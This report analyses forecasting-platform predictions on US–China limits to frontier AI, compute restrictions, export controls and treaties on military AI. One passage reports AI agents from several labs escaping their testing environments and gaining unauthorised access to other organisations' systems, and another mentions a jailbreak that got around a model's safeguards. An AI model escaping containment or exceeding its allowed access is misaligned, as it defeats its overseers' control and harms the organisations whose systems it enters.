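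Despite these demands, the price was 9% with six traders on 7 March 2026 and 6% with ten traders three days later. These prices imply annual rates of 11% and 7%, at least twice the Metaculus rate. This is most likely because few traders in such a small market have a reason to push the price down to 1% or 2%. A trader who bought No at 94 would earn about 6% after nearly ten months.

| Question | Deadline | Date of reading | Forecast | Forecasters or traders | Annual rate |
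|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: US–China agreement to limit frontier AI | 1 January 2029 | 4 June 2026 | 9% | 144 | 3.6% |
| Metaculus: US–China treaty signed (probably) | 1 January 2030 | 4 June 2026 | 12% | 31 | 3.5% |
| Manifold: moratorium with enforcement | 1 January 2034 | 25 March 2026 | 23% | 9 | 3.3% |
| Manifold: extinction-risk agreement | 1 January 2027 | 7 March 2026 | 9% | 6 | 11% |
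| Manifold: extinction-risk agreement | 1 January 2027 | 10 March 2026 | 6% | 10 | 7% |

Manifold also has a market on a "significant global slowdown" in frontier AI development by the end of 2027. It resolves Yes if at least two of these three things happen:

- Three of the top five AI-producing countries sign a formal agreement to limit or pause certain types of AI development.
- Three of the top five AI laboratories commit to significant voluntary slowdowns and carry them out.
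- Three of the top five countries put up substantial regulatory barriers to rapid AI development.

This market could resolve Yes without any international agreement, if laboratories voluntarily slowed down and three governments regulated AI. A strict treaty between the United States and China that forced their companies to slow down would not by itself resolve the market Yes, because the agreement would lack a third country, the slowdown would not be voluntary, and regulatory barriers would exist in only two countries.

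The chance that at least two of the three conditions are met depends heavily on whether they have a common cause. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least two would be 2.8%. If they always occurred together, for example because only a disaster could bring any of them about, it would be 10%. The slowdown must also be explicitly connected to concerns about AI safety, so one caused by a shortage of chips or money would not count.

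In August 2025 the market's creator narrowed the regulatory condition from major AI-producing countries to the top five in a Stanford University ranking. Before the change, a trader could have argued that the European Union's AI law put up barriers in France, Germany and other member states. That argument no longer works because no EU country was in the top five of the 2024 ranking.

### Rivalry and verification

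In July 2026, 96 forecasters on Metaculus put *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* at 10%. Metaculus users listed highly visible incidents as a reason a chief executive might make such a pledge. They listed the lack of incentives and the push towards more autonomous AI as reasons against it. Analysts of US–China relations give similar reasons for doubting a deal between governments.

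*US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion article published in The Indian Express after the September summit, describes a collective action problem in which neither laboratories nor governments want to slow down first, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. A laboratory that delays a product for safety reasons may lose customers and investors to a competitor, and a government that restrains its laboratories may lose its lead to another country.

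The Chinese government has another reason to refuse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it in second place permanently, so Washington will need to use threats to get a mutual deal. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (Korea Times, 2026) cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

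Some Americans oppose limits for the opposite reason. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, from May 2026, supports talks but warns against letting them drift towards enforceable limits, because other countries could use American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and the Biological Weapons Convention both began with talks.

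How much the United States would lose by limiting AI development depends on the size of its lead. On 4 June 2026, 49 forecasters on Metaculus expected it to be about two months ahead of the rest of the world on AI benchmarks at the start of 2027. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a lead this short, a unilateral American pause would be nearly useless, which supports the case against unilateral limits. But a mutual pause would also leave China only a few months behind, so Salib's objection would be weaker. The United States might then find the deal harder to accept, because it would give up the chance to widen its lead.

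Neither government would trust the other to keep a promise to limit or halt frontier AI. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposes an agreement on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust. Scher and colleagues consider it practical to verify compliance because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. They warn that verification will become harder if chips spread more widely or new methods let developers train dangerous systems with fewer chips.

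The difficulty of verification is therefore a reason to forecast a low probability before 2029, but a weaker one if the question can resolve Yes without inspections. The governments would have little to build on. According to figures from the research group Concordia AI, cited by The Korea Times, only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any of their releases over the previous year. The Korea Times concludes that each side should first try to learn what the other fears and how it manages those fears.

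ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a similar split between AI safety advocates and people who have negotiated with China. Advocates have proposed Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Former negotiators, who know how hard it was to get even modest statements from Beijing, expect much less. ChinaTalk recommends starting with a working group on one or two narrow subjects. A 9% forecast for any limit before 2029 is much closer to the negotiators' view.

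### Warning incidents and calls to slow down

The main argument for a higher forecast is that a frightening accident could change both governments' minds. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later, the two countries agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. This slightly overstates the contrast, since both had already signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent. The Council adds that Chinese leaders have no comparable experience, and considers them far less likely to accept constraints on AI development than they were to keep AI out of nuclear weapons decisions.

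A forecaster who accepts this argument can still arrive at 9%. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to a frightening AI accident before 2029, and a 20% chance to an agreement if one happens. She would then have to give an agreement about a 4.3% chance without an accident, because 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4.3% = 9%. Two thirds of her forecast would come from the accident scenario, and she should raise it to 20% if an accident occurs.

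In the months before Trump and Xi's September 2026 summit, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta escaped their testing environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to The Indian Express. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophe put AI at the top of the summit's agenda. But Trump still wanted to leave AI development largely as it was. Two days before Xi's visit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that there was an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

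These incidents were far less frightening than a nuclear standoff, so they do not refute the argument from the missile crisis, but they suggest that moderate accidents mostly raise the chance of modest agreements. The Indian Express considers crisis communication the most feasible form of cooperation, because neither government wants a runaway system or a misattributed cyberattack to start a conflict. Both governments can set up a warning channel without slowing down their AI laboratories.

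In 2026, staff at AI companies also published a letter calling for the industry to pace AI development. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, one company replied that it supported a verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that developers should coordinate to slow future work as needed to build confidence in safety measures. Neither company formally paused in response. The think tank warned that important groups might not take up the idea until the American or Chinese government made pacing a priority, or at least a possibility.

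The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took the call for international cooperation to the United Nations in September, but Trump rejected it in his address there. So the letter has probably raised the chance that companies slow down more than the chance that governments agree. Even in June, traders on Kalshi gave a 13% chance that at least one of four companies would pause before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. The figure is high partly because the rules accept a pause in "any AI research training or development" for safety reasons, so a single company could settle the market by halting one project.

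Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* would resolve yes only if a company paused all its training runs above a certain size before 2026. In February 2025, its probability was 4%. Traders in *What will happen in 2026* can bet on whether frontier companies will agree among themselves to pause for at least a month. Neither kind of pause would count as an agreement between the United States and China.

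## Forecasts of limits on computing power

Proposals to limit frontier AI usually set the limit in compute, meaning the chips a developer uses and the calculations those chips perform to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) gives the main reasons for choosing compute. Nobody can train a model without it, and more of it generally makes a model more capable, although capabilities sometimes jump unexpectedly. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts and an outsider can verify it afterwards, whereas negotiators have no comparable number for how dangerous a model is.

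Existing laws use compute thresholds to assign extra duties, not to forbid anything. The European Union's AI Act imposes requirements on providers of models with systemic risk, a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company may exceed that threshold if it meets the requirements. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, and a cap at the same level would forbid all of them.

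A government could cap the number of calculations in a single training run or the hardware that one company may own. A company that obeyed a cap on training runs could still own any number of chips and use them to serve customers or to train many smaller models. Metaculus's questions on compute are about hardware.

### Metaculus's questions on US restrictions

Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023) opened on 17 May 2023 with a deadline at the end of 2025. A Yes required the United States to limit the total capacity that "individuals or companies are allowed to have". Manifold users traded on a copy of the question with the same title and background text. According to that text, US law in May 2023 let anyone own and run any amount of hardware. The text compares a possible limit to the rules on weapons, chemicals and human labour, and adds that concerns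 about cryptography, cryptocurrency or the environment might also lead to one.

Export controls, which stop companies from selling chips or software abroad without a licence, would not count under this wording because they don't limit what an American company may own. Forecasters seem to have understood the difference. In January 2025, 74 Metaculus users gave a 75% probability to *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, while the compute question had been at 1% a few months earlier.

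| Deadline | Date of reading | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | September 2024 | 2% | – |
| Before 2026 | October 2024 | 1% | 38 |
| Before 2026 | September 2025 | 0.6% | – |
| Before 2026 | About 30 October 2025 | 0.1% | 80 |
| Before 2050 | September 2024 | 42% | 100 |
| Before 2050 | 4 June 2026 | 39.9% | 106 |

The question with the 2025 deadline resolved No. By the end of October 2025, none of its 80 forecasters had left a comment, probably because there was little to argue about after the Trump administration had spent the year removing rules on AI. Manifold's market, which had 15 traders, was still at 1.5% in mid-December. With about two weeks left, that was equivalent to a chance of roughly 30% a year, which is implausibly high. As in Manifold's market on an extinction-risk agreement, traders had little to gain from correcting the price.

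The longer question, Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022), is a year older. The user haukurth opened it on 21 May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) used it as an example of how forecasts about AI could help policymakers, and stressed that a forecasting question must be clearly defined. The Metaculus question's title is vague by that standard, since "restrictions on compute capacity" could mean a cap on the chips a laboratory may own, a licence for large data centres or a ban on cryptocurrency mining.

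Local opposition to data centres could lead to such a restriction without any concern about powerful AI. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that New York's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on data centres on 4 June 2026. A state law is not a restriction by the United States, and a pause on building does not limit what a company already owns. But if Congress passed a national moratorium, a resolver would find it hard to decide whether it counted.

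The forecast for 2050 fell from 42% in September 2024 to 39.9% on 4 June 2026, and the passage of time explains the whole fall. The 42% forecast implied a chance of about 2.1% a year, and at that rate it would have fallen to 39.8%. The implied annual chance therefore barely changed, despite a new administration and much faster AI progress. This is probably because few people revisited the question, which gained only six new forecasters in 20 months.

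The 2.1% annual rate is an average over a quarter of a century. The October 2024 forecast of 1% before 2026 implied about 0.8% a year, so forecasters apparently expected restrictions to become more likely over time. The forecasts on being party to a US–China treaty had the opposite pattern, with the highest annual rate in the first years. A domestic restriction does not need China's consent, so a few years without one are little evidence of whether it is possible. Its chances would depend more on how alarming AI becomes.

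Individual forecasts also varied widely around the average. In a reading with 101 forecasters, the middle half of the forecasts put the chance of American limits on compute by 2050 at between 22% and 60%. Over 25 years, these figures imply annual chances of about 1.0% and 3.6%.

### Would a restriction slow AI down?

Metaculus also paired the question on restrictions before 2026 with one on when AI systems will become able to develop AI software. In Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, 12 forecasters put that date at 13 July 2028 if the United States restricted compute and 10 April 2027 if it did not. The United States did not restrict compute before 2026, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed a restriction. The other forecast stays open until the date is known.

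The two dates are 15 months apart but, as in the TikTok pair, the condition may not have caused the whole difference. A government that restricted compute within two and a half years would probably be reacting to an event such as an accident or a sudden advance in AI.

If AI in such a world were a year ahead of schedule, AI systems would have been able to develop AI software by April 2026 without a limit. A limit that postponed this until July 2028 would then have caused a delay of 27 months, not 15. But if the limit came from an environmental campaign when AI was a year behind schedule, it would account for only three of the 15 months.

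Another pair of conditional Metaculus questions suggests that forecasters do connect restrictions with fast progress. In *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?*, 52 forecasters put the chance of US compute restrictions before 2050 at 30% if machines match human intelligence by 2040, and at 15% if they do not. If the 12 people in the other pair thought the same way, the 15 months understate the delay they expected from a limit. However, the 30% and 15% imply an overall forecast between those two figures, whatever the chance of parity, while the main question on the same event has stayed at around 40%. At least one of the two groups' forecasts must be wrong or out of date.

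The 12 forecasters also had almost no incentive to think carefully about the 2028 date. Because the forecast chance of a restriction was about 1%, they could expect Metaculus to annul their forecasts of the date 99 times out of 100, so a careful answer would hardly ever affect their scores. The condition also did not specify how strict the limit had to be, so they had to average over everything from a token rule to a severe one. The pair of forecasts is reasonable evidence that a dozen people expected a compute limit to coincide with slower AI progress. It is very weak evidence about the size of the delay, and no evidence about a limit that China also accepted, because the condition covered only American law.

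### RAND's question on export controls

Export controls are the main legal tool the United States has used against the spread of advanced AI, though they cannot cap what a company does at home. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), question 1679 on the RAND site, opened on 4 November 2025. It would resolve Yes if the government put new or expanded controls explicitly targeting frontier AI development into effect by 31 July 2026.

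The controls had to cover at least one of three things: the weights of frontier models, computing resources specifically for training those models, or cloud access for developing or training them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Ordinary chip controls that did not mention AI development did not qualify. The rule also had to be legally enforceable and to "apply broadly and not be limited to a single country or entity".

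The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it largely exempted 18 close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Officials had not formally rescinded the rule when question 1679 opened.

The crowd's forecast fell on an earlier question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, which covered AI chips, cloud access and model weights. Like the later question, it excluded measures limited to a single country or entity. The controls had to take effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus was 10% in mid-December 2025, down 45 points from 9 May. That implies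 a forecast of about 55% four days before the Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule. The final forecast was 5%, and the question resolved No because no broad replacement for the rule had arrived.

Other questions of this kind followed a similar course. In September 2024, Metaculus users gave an 11% chance that the United States would restrict Chinese developers' access to American cloud computing before 2025. The forecast ended at 1%, and Metaculus resolved the question No. Question 1679 had a narrower subject than its predecessor and ran for nearly nine months, so a forecaster relying on this record would have started with a low probability.

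### Did the directive of 12 June 2026 count?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on an AI model in a new way, ordering Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also covered its foreign employees. Because the company could not separate users by nationality at such short notice, it switched both models off for everyone.

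Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as the public version with safeguards and Mythos 5 as a limited release with some of them removed. The government had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards, that might let users find software vulnerabilities for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws.

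The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as company-specific. A second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners using Mythos 5. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement altogether, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

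The table compares the directive with the rules of question 1679.

| Requirement | The directive | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026 | In force from 12 to 30 June 2026 | Yes |
| Legally enforceable | Anthropic needed a licence and complied | Yes, though a customer sued |
| Aimed at frontier models | Anthropic's two most capable models | Yes |
| Covers weights, training hardware or cloud access for development | Covered any export of the models and any foreign use of them | Partly |
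| Regulation text names models, weights or training | A letter to one company named the models | Doubtful |
| Official source confirms it | An official confirmed it, and Bloomberg published the letter | Doubtful |
| Not limited to one country or entity | Bound one company, but covered foreigners of every nationality | Probably not |

The withdrawal on 30 June does not affect the answer. The criteria required the control to take effect within the period but set no minimum duration, so a broad control that lasted 18 days would have met them.

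The question will probably resolve No, mainly because the control must not be limited to one entity. Someone arguing for Yes could say that an "entity" in export control usually means a foreign recipient, such as a blacklisted company, and that the directive shut out every foreign national in the world. RAND's earlier question supports this reading a little, since it accepted global controls with exceptions for "certain countries or organizations", which sounds like a list of recipients. But the criteria also require the control to apply broadly, and the directive left every other American developer free to export comparable models.

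Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, which might suggest that the controls covered more than one company. But Mayer Brown, apparently describing the same case, writes that an unnamed developer released new models to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June at the government's request. A request is not legally enforceable, so it would not have counted toward a Yes. The executive order of 2 June on frontier models would not have counted either, because the cooperation it set up was voluntary.

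It is less clear what the controls covered than how broadly they applied. A licence requirement for exporting a model surely covers sending its weights abroad, which was one of the three qualifying categories. But the government was worried about people using a finished model, not about foreigners developing a new one, and sending prompts to Fable 5 over the internet is not "cloud access for frontier AI development" in any ordinary sense.

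Such access may not even be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code, and that the Commerce Department has traditionally required a transfer of that kind. The department might reply that a competitor can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay considers this a stretch because the rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department lacks it.

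The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs an expert panel on AI, decided in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* that the directive did not meet the institute's criterion for a government blocking a model, because Anthropic had already released both models.

The directive should still change what forecasters think about American controls. In January 2025, the crowd on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* gave an 89% chance that the United States would deny trained models to some entities, but only a 5% chance that it would deny them to everyone outside the country except under licence. In June 2026, more than five months after the question's deadline, the government imposed almost exactly that broader restriction, though for only two models and 18 days.

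Participants in a 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute expected little meaningful US policy on AI before 2027, though they thought it more likely if an incident occurred. They considered the most promising measures to be export controls on models and restrictions on access through APIs, which let other software use a model. The US government later turned to both measures within hours of deciding that it faced a security problem.

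But the government retreated almost as quickly. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from the episode not to depend on American AI, and note that the Chinese lab Z.ai released a freely downloadable model the next day, advertising it as open to users everywhere. Such drawbacks make a lasting restriction less attractive. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a general control based on technical criteria, which would probably have satisfied question 1679 if published in time.

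The directive did not restrict compute, since Anthropic could still own any number of chips and train models of any size. The 39.9% forecast for compute restrictions before 2050 predates the letter by eight days, so it does not reflect anything forecasters learned from it.

### An international cap on compute

No forecasting platform appears to have a question on whether governments will agree on an international cap on compute. The nearest forecasts concern single countries. On Manifold, traders put the chance that China would submit to voluntary caps on training compute by the end of 2025 at 1%, and the chance that any developed country would limit training compute by 2026 at 17%. The second price was still 17% in mid-December 2025, when the United States was at 1.5% in the same list of markets. Some traders may have thought that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would count, although it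 only triggers duties and does not limit compute. The price of *Will the US require purchasers of large numbers of GPUs to report*, a market on the weaker measure of reporting GPU use, fell from 18% in July 2025 to 3% in mid-December.

Metaculus forecasters give the United States and China a 9% chance of agreeing to limit frontier AI before 2029. An agreement between them to cap training compute would be one such limit, so the chance of one by then should be no higher than 9%. It is probably not far below that, because compute is the easiest thing for the two governments to measure and check. The 9% does not cover a cap without China, which could come about separately.

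The Manifold market on an enforced moratorium, at 23% by the end of 2033, is the closest to a forecast of an international cap on compute, because the moratorium's threshold for halting training would almost certainly be an amount of compute. But the 23% also covers other ways of preventing AGI.

The American and international forecasts do not fit together well. The international forecast of 9% by the start of 2029 implies about 3.6% a year. The question on US compute restrictions implies only 2.1% a year, or about 5.4% over the same period, even though it counts restrictions adopted for any reason, with or without China. Both forecasts can be right if many of the agreements forecasters have in mind would limit training runs or research but not hardware ownership. The simpler explanation is that different people answered the two questions, and those who answered the compute question have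 rarely returned to it.

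## Forecasts of agreements on military AI

The United States and China have not agreed to any common limit on training runs or chips. On military AI, they have agreed only that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years but have not started negotiating a binding treaty.

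Forecasters have mostly given low probabilities to a treaty on autonomous weapons. The best-known forecasting study of AI and nuclear weapons did not include a question about a declaration like the one Biden and Xi made.

### The Pro Forecasters' study of AI and nuclear weapons

On 21 September 2022, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and Metaculus announced a joint project to estimate which confidence-building measures might succeed between nuclear rivals. Such measures, for example a hotline or advance notice of missile tests, reduce the chance that one state misreads the other and accidentally escalates a crisis. The project began with the relationship between the United States and China, according to IST's *IST to Partner with Metaculus on Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022).

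Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) published the first results the same day in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*. Their questions covered the dangers that confidence-building measures would have to reduce, including AI in nuclear command systems and clashes between American and Chinese forces, but not the measures themselves.

IST's staff first imagined worst-case scenarios and identified the trends that would have to combine to produce them. They then worked with Metaculus to write questions about those trends. Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, who have excellent records and come from the top 2% of the platform's users, answered the questions with help from specialists in nuclear weapons and policy. Wehsener and colleagues report the median forecasts but not the number of forecasters, so readers cannot tell how much one person's forecast could have affected the results.

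| Question | Deadline | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The US uses a neural network in nuclear command | 1 January 2028 | 20% |
| China uses a neural network in nuclear command | 1 January 2028 | 15% |
| The US fields weapons on uncrewed naval vehicles | None (asks for a date) | September 2025 |
| China fields weapons on uncrewed naval vehicles | None (asks for a date) | May 2026 |
| China's share of high-impact AI publications | 2027 | 30% of the world total |
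| Chinese military action in contested territory, with at least five deaths | 2028 | 27% |
| US–China air or naval incident with military casualties | 2028 | 19% |
| China tests a nuclear weapon | 2028 | 8% |
| China abandons its policy of no first use of nuclear weapons | 2028 | 5% |

The questions on nuclear command required a neural network, the kind of AI program behind most recent advances, to be an essential part of a listed task, such as planning a missile's path, selecting targets or removing noise from signals. AI that only helped with war games did not count. The network had to be in use by 2028, but evidence of it could appear as late as 1 January 2038.

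The forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks for these tasks, because it had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems to replace. But their forecast for China was lower, because the question would resolve Yes only if the adoption became public. One forecaster estimated a 60% chance that the United States would adopt them and a 35% chance that this would become public, for a combined 21%. For China, the same forecaster's estimates were 70% and 15%, for a combined 10.5%.

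Secrecy also lowered the forecast of a Chinese nuclear test, because most of the forecasters believed the true chance was above 8% but that the world might never learn of a test. Activity at Lop Nur, China's test site, raised the forecast, while computer simulations and general respect for the test ban treaty kept it low.

For fighting in contested territory, the forecasters started from a base rate of earlier incidents, including those on China's border with India. They argued at length over the 2020 clash in the Galwan Valley, because public reports did not establish whether Chinese troops had crossed the line of control. Several expected China to try to take Taiwanese territory eventually, but thought a shortage of ships and dependence on exports to the West would hinder an attempt within five years. The forecasters thought an incident between American and Chinese forces was less likely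 than the growing traffic in the South China Sea would suggest, because both militaries were using more drones and shooting one down causes no casualties.

The forecasters did not expect technology to delay the arming of uncrewed ships, because Israel had since 2005 used a boat that could carry a remote-controlled gun. They thought China might threaten to drop its policy of no first use of nuclear weapons to deter countries from helping Taiwan. But they also thought that keeping the policy would signal confidence in China's conventional forces, and they gave it a 95% chance of surviving.

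IST examined confidence-building measures themselves in another project, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, which the US State Department sponsored. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI carefully and responsibly.

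None of the Pro Forecasters' questions could resolve Yes because of the Lima statement, so their study gives no probability for it. The closest questions were about neural networks in nuclear command. The statement hardly affects them, because a state could let a neural network filter radar signals, or even propose targets, while a person still decided whether to launch. A forecaster therefore had little reason to change the 20% and 15% forecasts after the statement.

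In Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm* (2021), users forecast whether the Pentagon's next review of nuclear policy would affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The community prediction was 78%, from 41 forecasters. The question resolved Yes on 27 October 2022, when the Pentagon published the review. The review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

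So Biden already had the policy he affirmed in Lima. The American version was broader because it also covered the information a president would act on, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. Neither text defines human control, so an officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation might satisfy the Lima wording, depending on who interpreted it.

The two governments published no joint text. China's foreign ministry published its readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the next morning. It includes the sentence on human control but omits the one on military AI. About three and a half hours later, the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) gave both sentences under the heading of "common understandings", in almost the same words as the White House. The close match suggests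 that officials had settled the wording before the meeting.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement an agreement and said it was the first the two countries had made of this kind, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). But he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, did not predict further steps, and had no assurance that Donald Trump would uphold the statement.

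MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the statement was not a formal agreement. Each government had decided for its own reasons to keep humans in charge, so neither's restraint depended on the other's. In their account, the two sides negotiated when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. Unlike a typical treaty, the statement was unsigned and contained no legal duties, inspections or withdrawal procedure.

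A forecasting question on whether both governments would confirm a shared commitment on AI and nuclear weapons would have resolved Yes, because both readouts contain it. It would have resolved No if it had required a joint text or a binding agreement. If the question had asked about an "agreement" without defining the term, the resolver would have had to choose between Sullivan's description and MacCarthy and Schonander's.

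Biden and Xi had not agreed on even this modest sentence when they met in Woodside, California, a year earlier, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports months of Chinese resistance. A reporter pointed out to Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a Seoul conference text that excluded AI from nuclear launches. Asked how Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan replied only that the two sides had not had the agreement at Woodside and now had it.

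### Nuclear experts' forecasts, October 2024

Less than three weeks before the Lima meeting, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) also gave probabilities for measures to reduce nuclear risk. The study, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, nearly all of whom also completed a second survey on six policies. The median expert thought the six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

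The participants preferred two of the six: a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and a "failsafe review", in which each of these states examines its own forces for ways a weapon might go off by accident or mistake.

| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts, with $500 million of funding | Superforecasters, with $500 million of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
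| Crisis communications network | 15% | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 15% | 7% | 30% | 10% |

These forecasts assume that governments decide within about three years, so 15% corresponds to roughly 5% a year. That is low for measures that would not require any country to give up warheads. The number of countries involved probably explains much of it. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had an independent 80% chance of taking part, the chance that all nine would is only 13%.

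The Lima statement required agreement between two governments. By early November, a survey question about it would probably have drawn a forecast much higher than 15% if respondents had known that a summit was coming and that both sides were discussing the wording. Few people outside the two governments could have known about those discussions.

### The 2026 target for a treaty on autonomous weapons

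The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026 (Creutz, 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*).

On 2 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The three opponents were Russia, Belarus and North Korea, according to the American Society of International Law's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*. The resolution mentions a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In May 2025, 96 states attended consultations in New York at which the Secretary-General repeated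 his target, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UN General Assembly informal consultations in New York*.

Specialists close to the talks were less hopeful. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), said that negotiations might not begin until after 2026. States still disagreed about how to define an autonomous weapon and how to ensure human control over it.

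### Forecasts on autonomous weapons

In the Metaculus question *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition*, the forecast chance that the United States would sign a ban before 2031 fell from 11% in December 2024 to 5% in October 2025. The 11% implied a chance of about 1.9% a year, and at that rate the shorter time left would have lowered the forecast only to about 9.5%. At most two people joined the question in between, so most of the fall must have come from existing users who lowered their forecasts, perhaps because Trump had returned to office.

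| Question | Deadline | Date of reading | Forecast | Forecasters or traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: US signs a treaty banning autonomous weapons | Before 2031 | December 2024 | 11% | 46 |
| Metaculus: US signs a treaty banning autonomous weapons | Before 2031 | October 2025 | 5% | 48 |
| Manifold: new treaty signed by states with half the world's people | 23 March 2025 | September 2024 | 38% | – |
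| Manifold: new treaty signed by states with half the world's people | 23 March 2025 | February 2025 | 29% | 9 |
| Metaculus: a G20 country fields fully autonomous lethal weapons | None (asks for a date) | August 2025 | May 2031 | 17 |
| Metaculus: a G20 country fields fully autonomous lethal weapons | None (asks for a date) | October 2025 | April 2031 | 17 |

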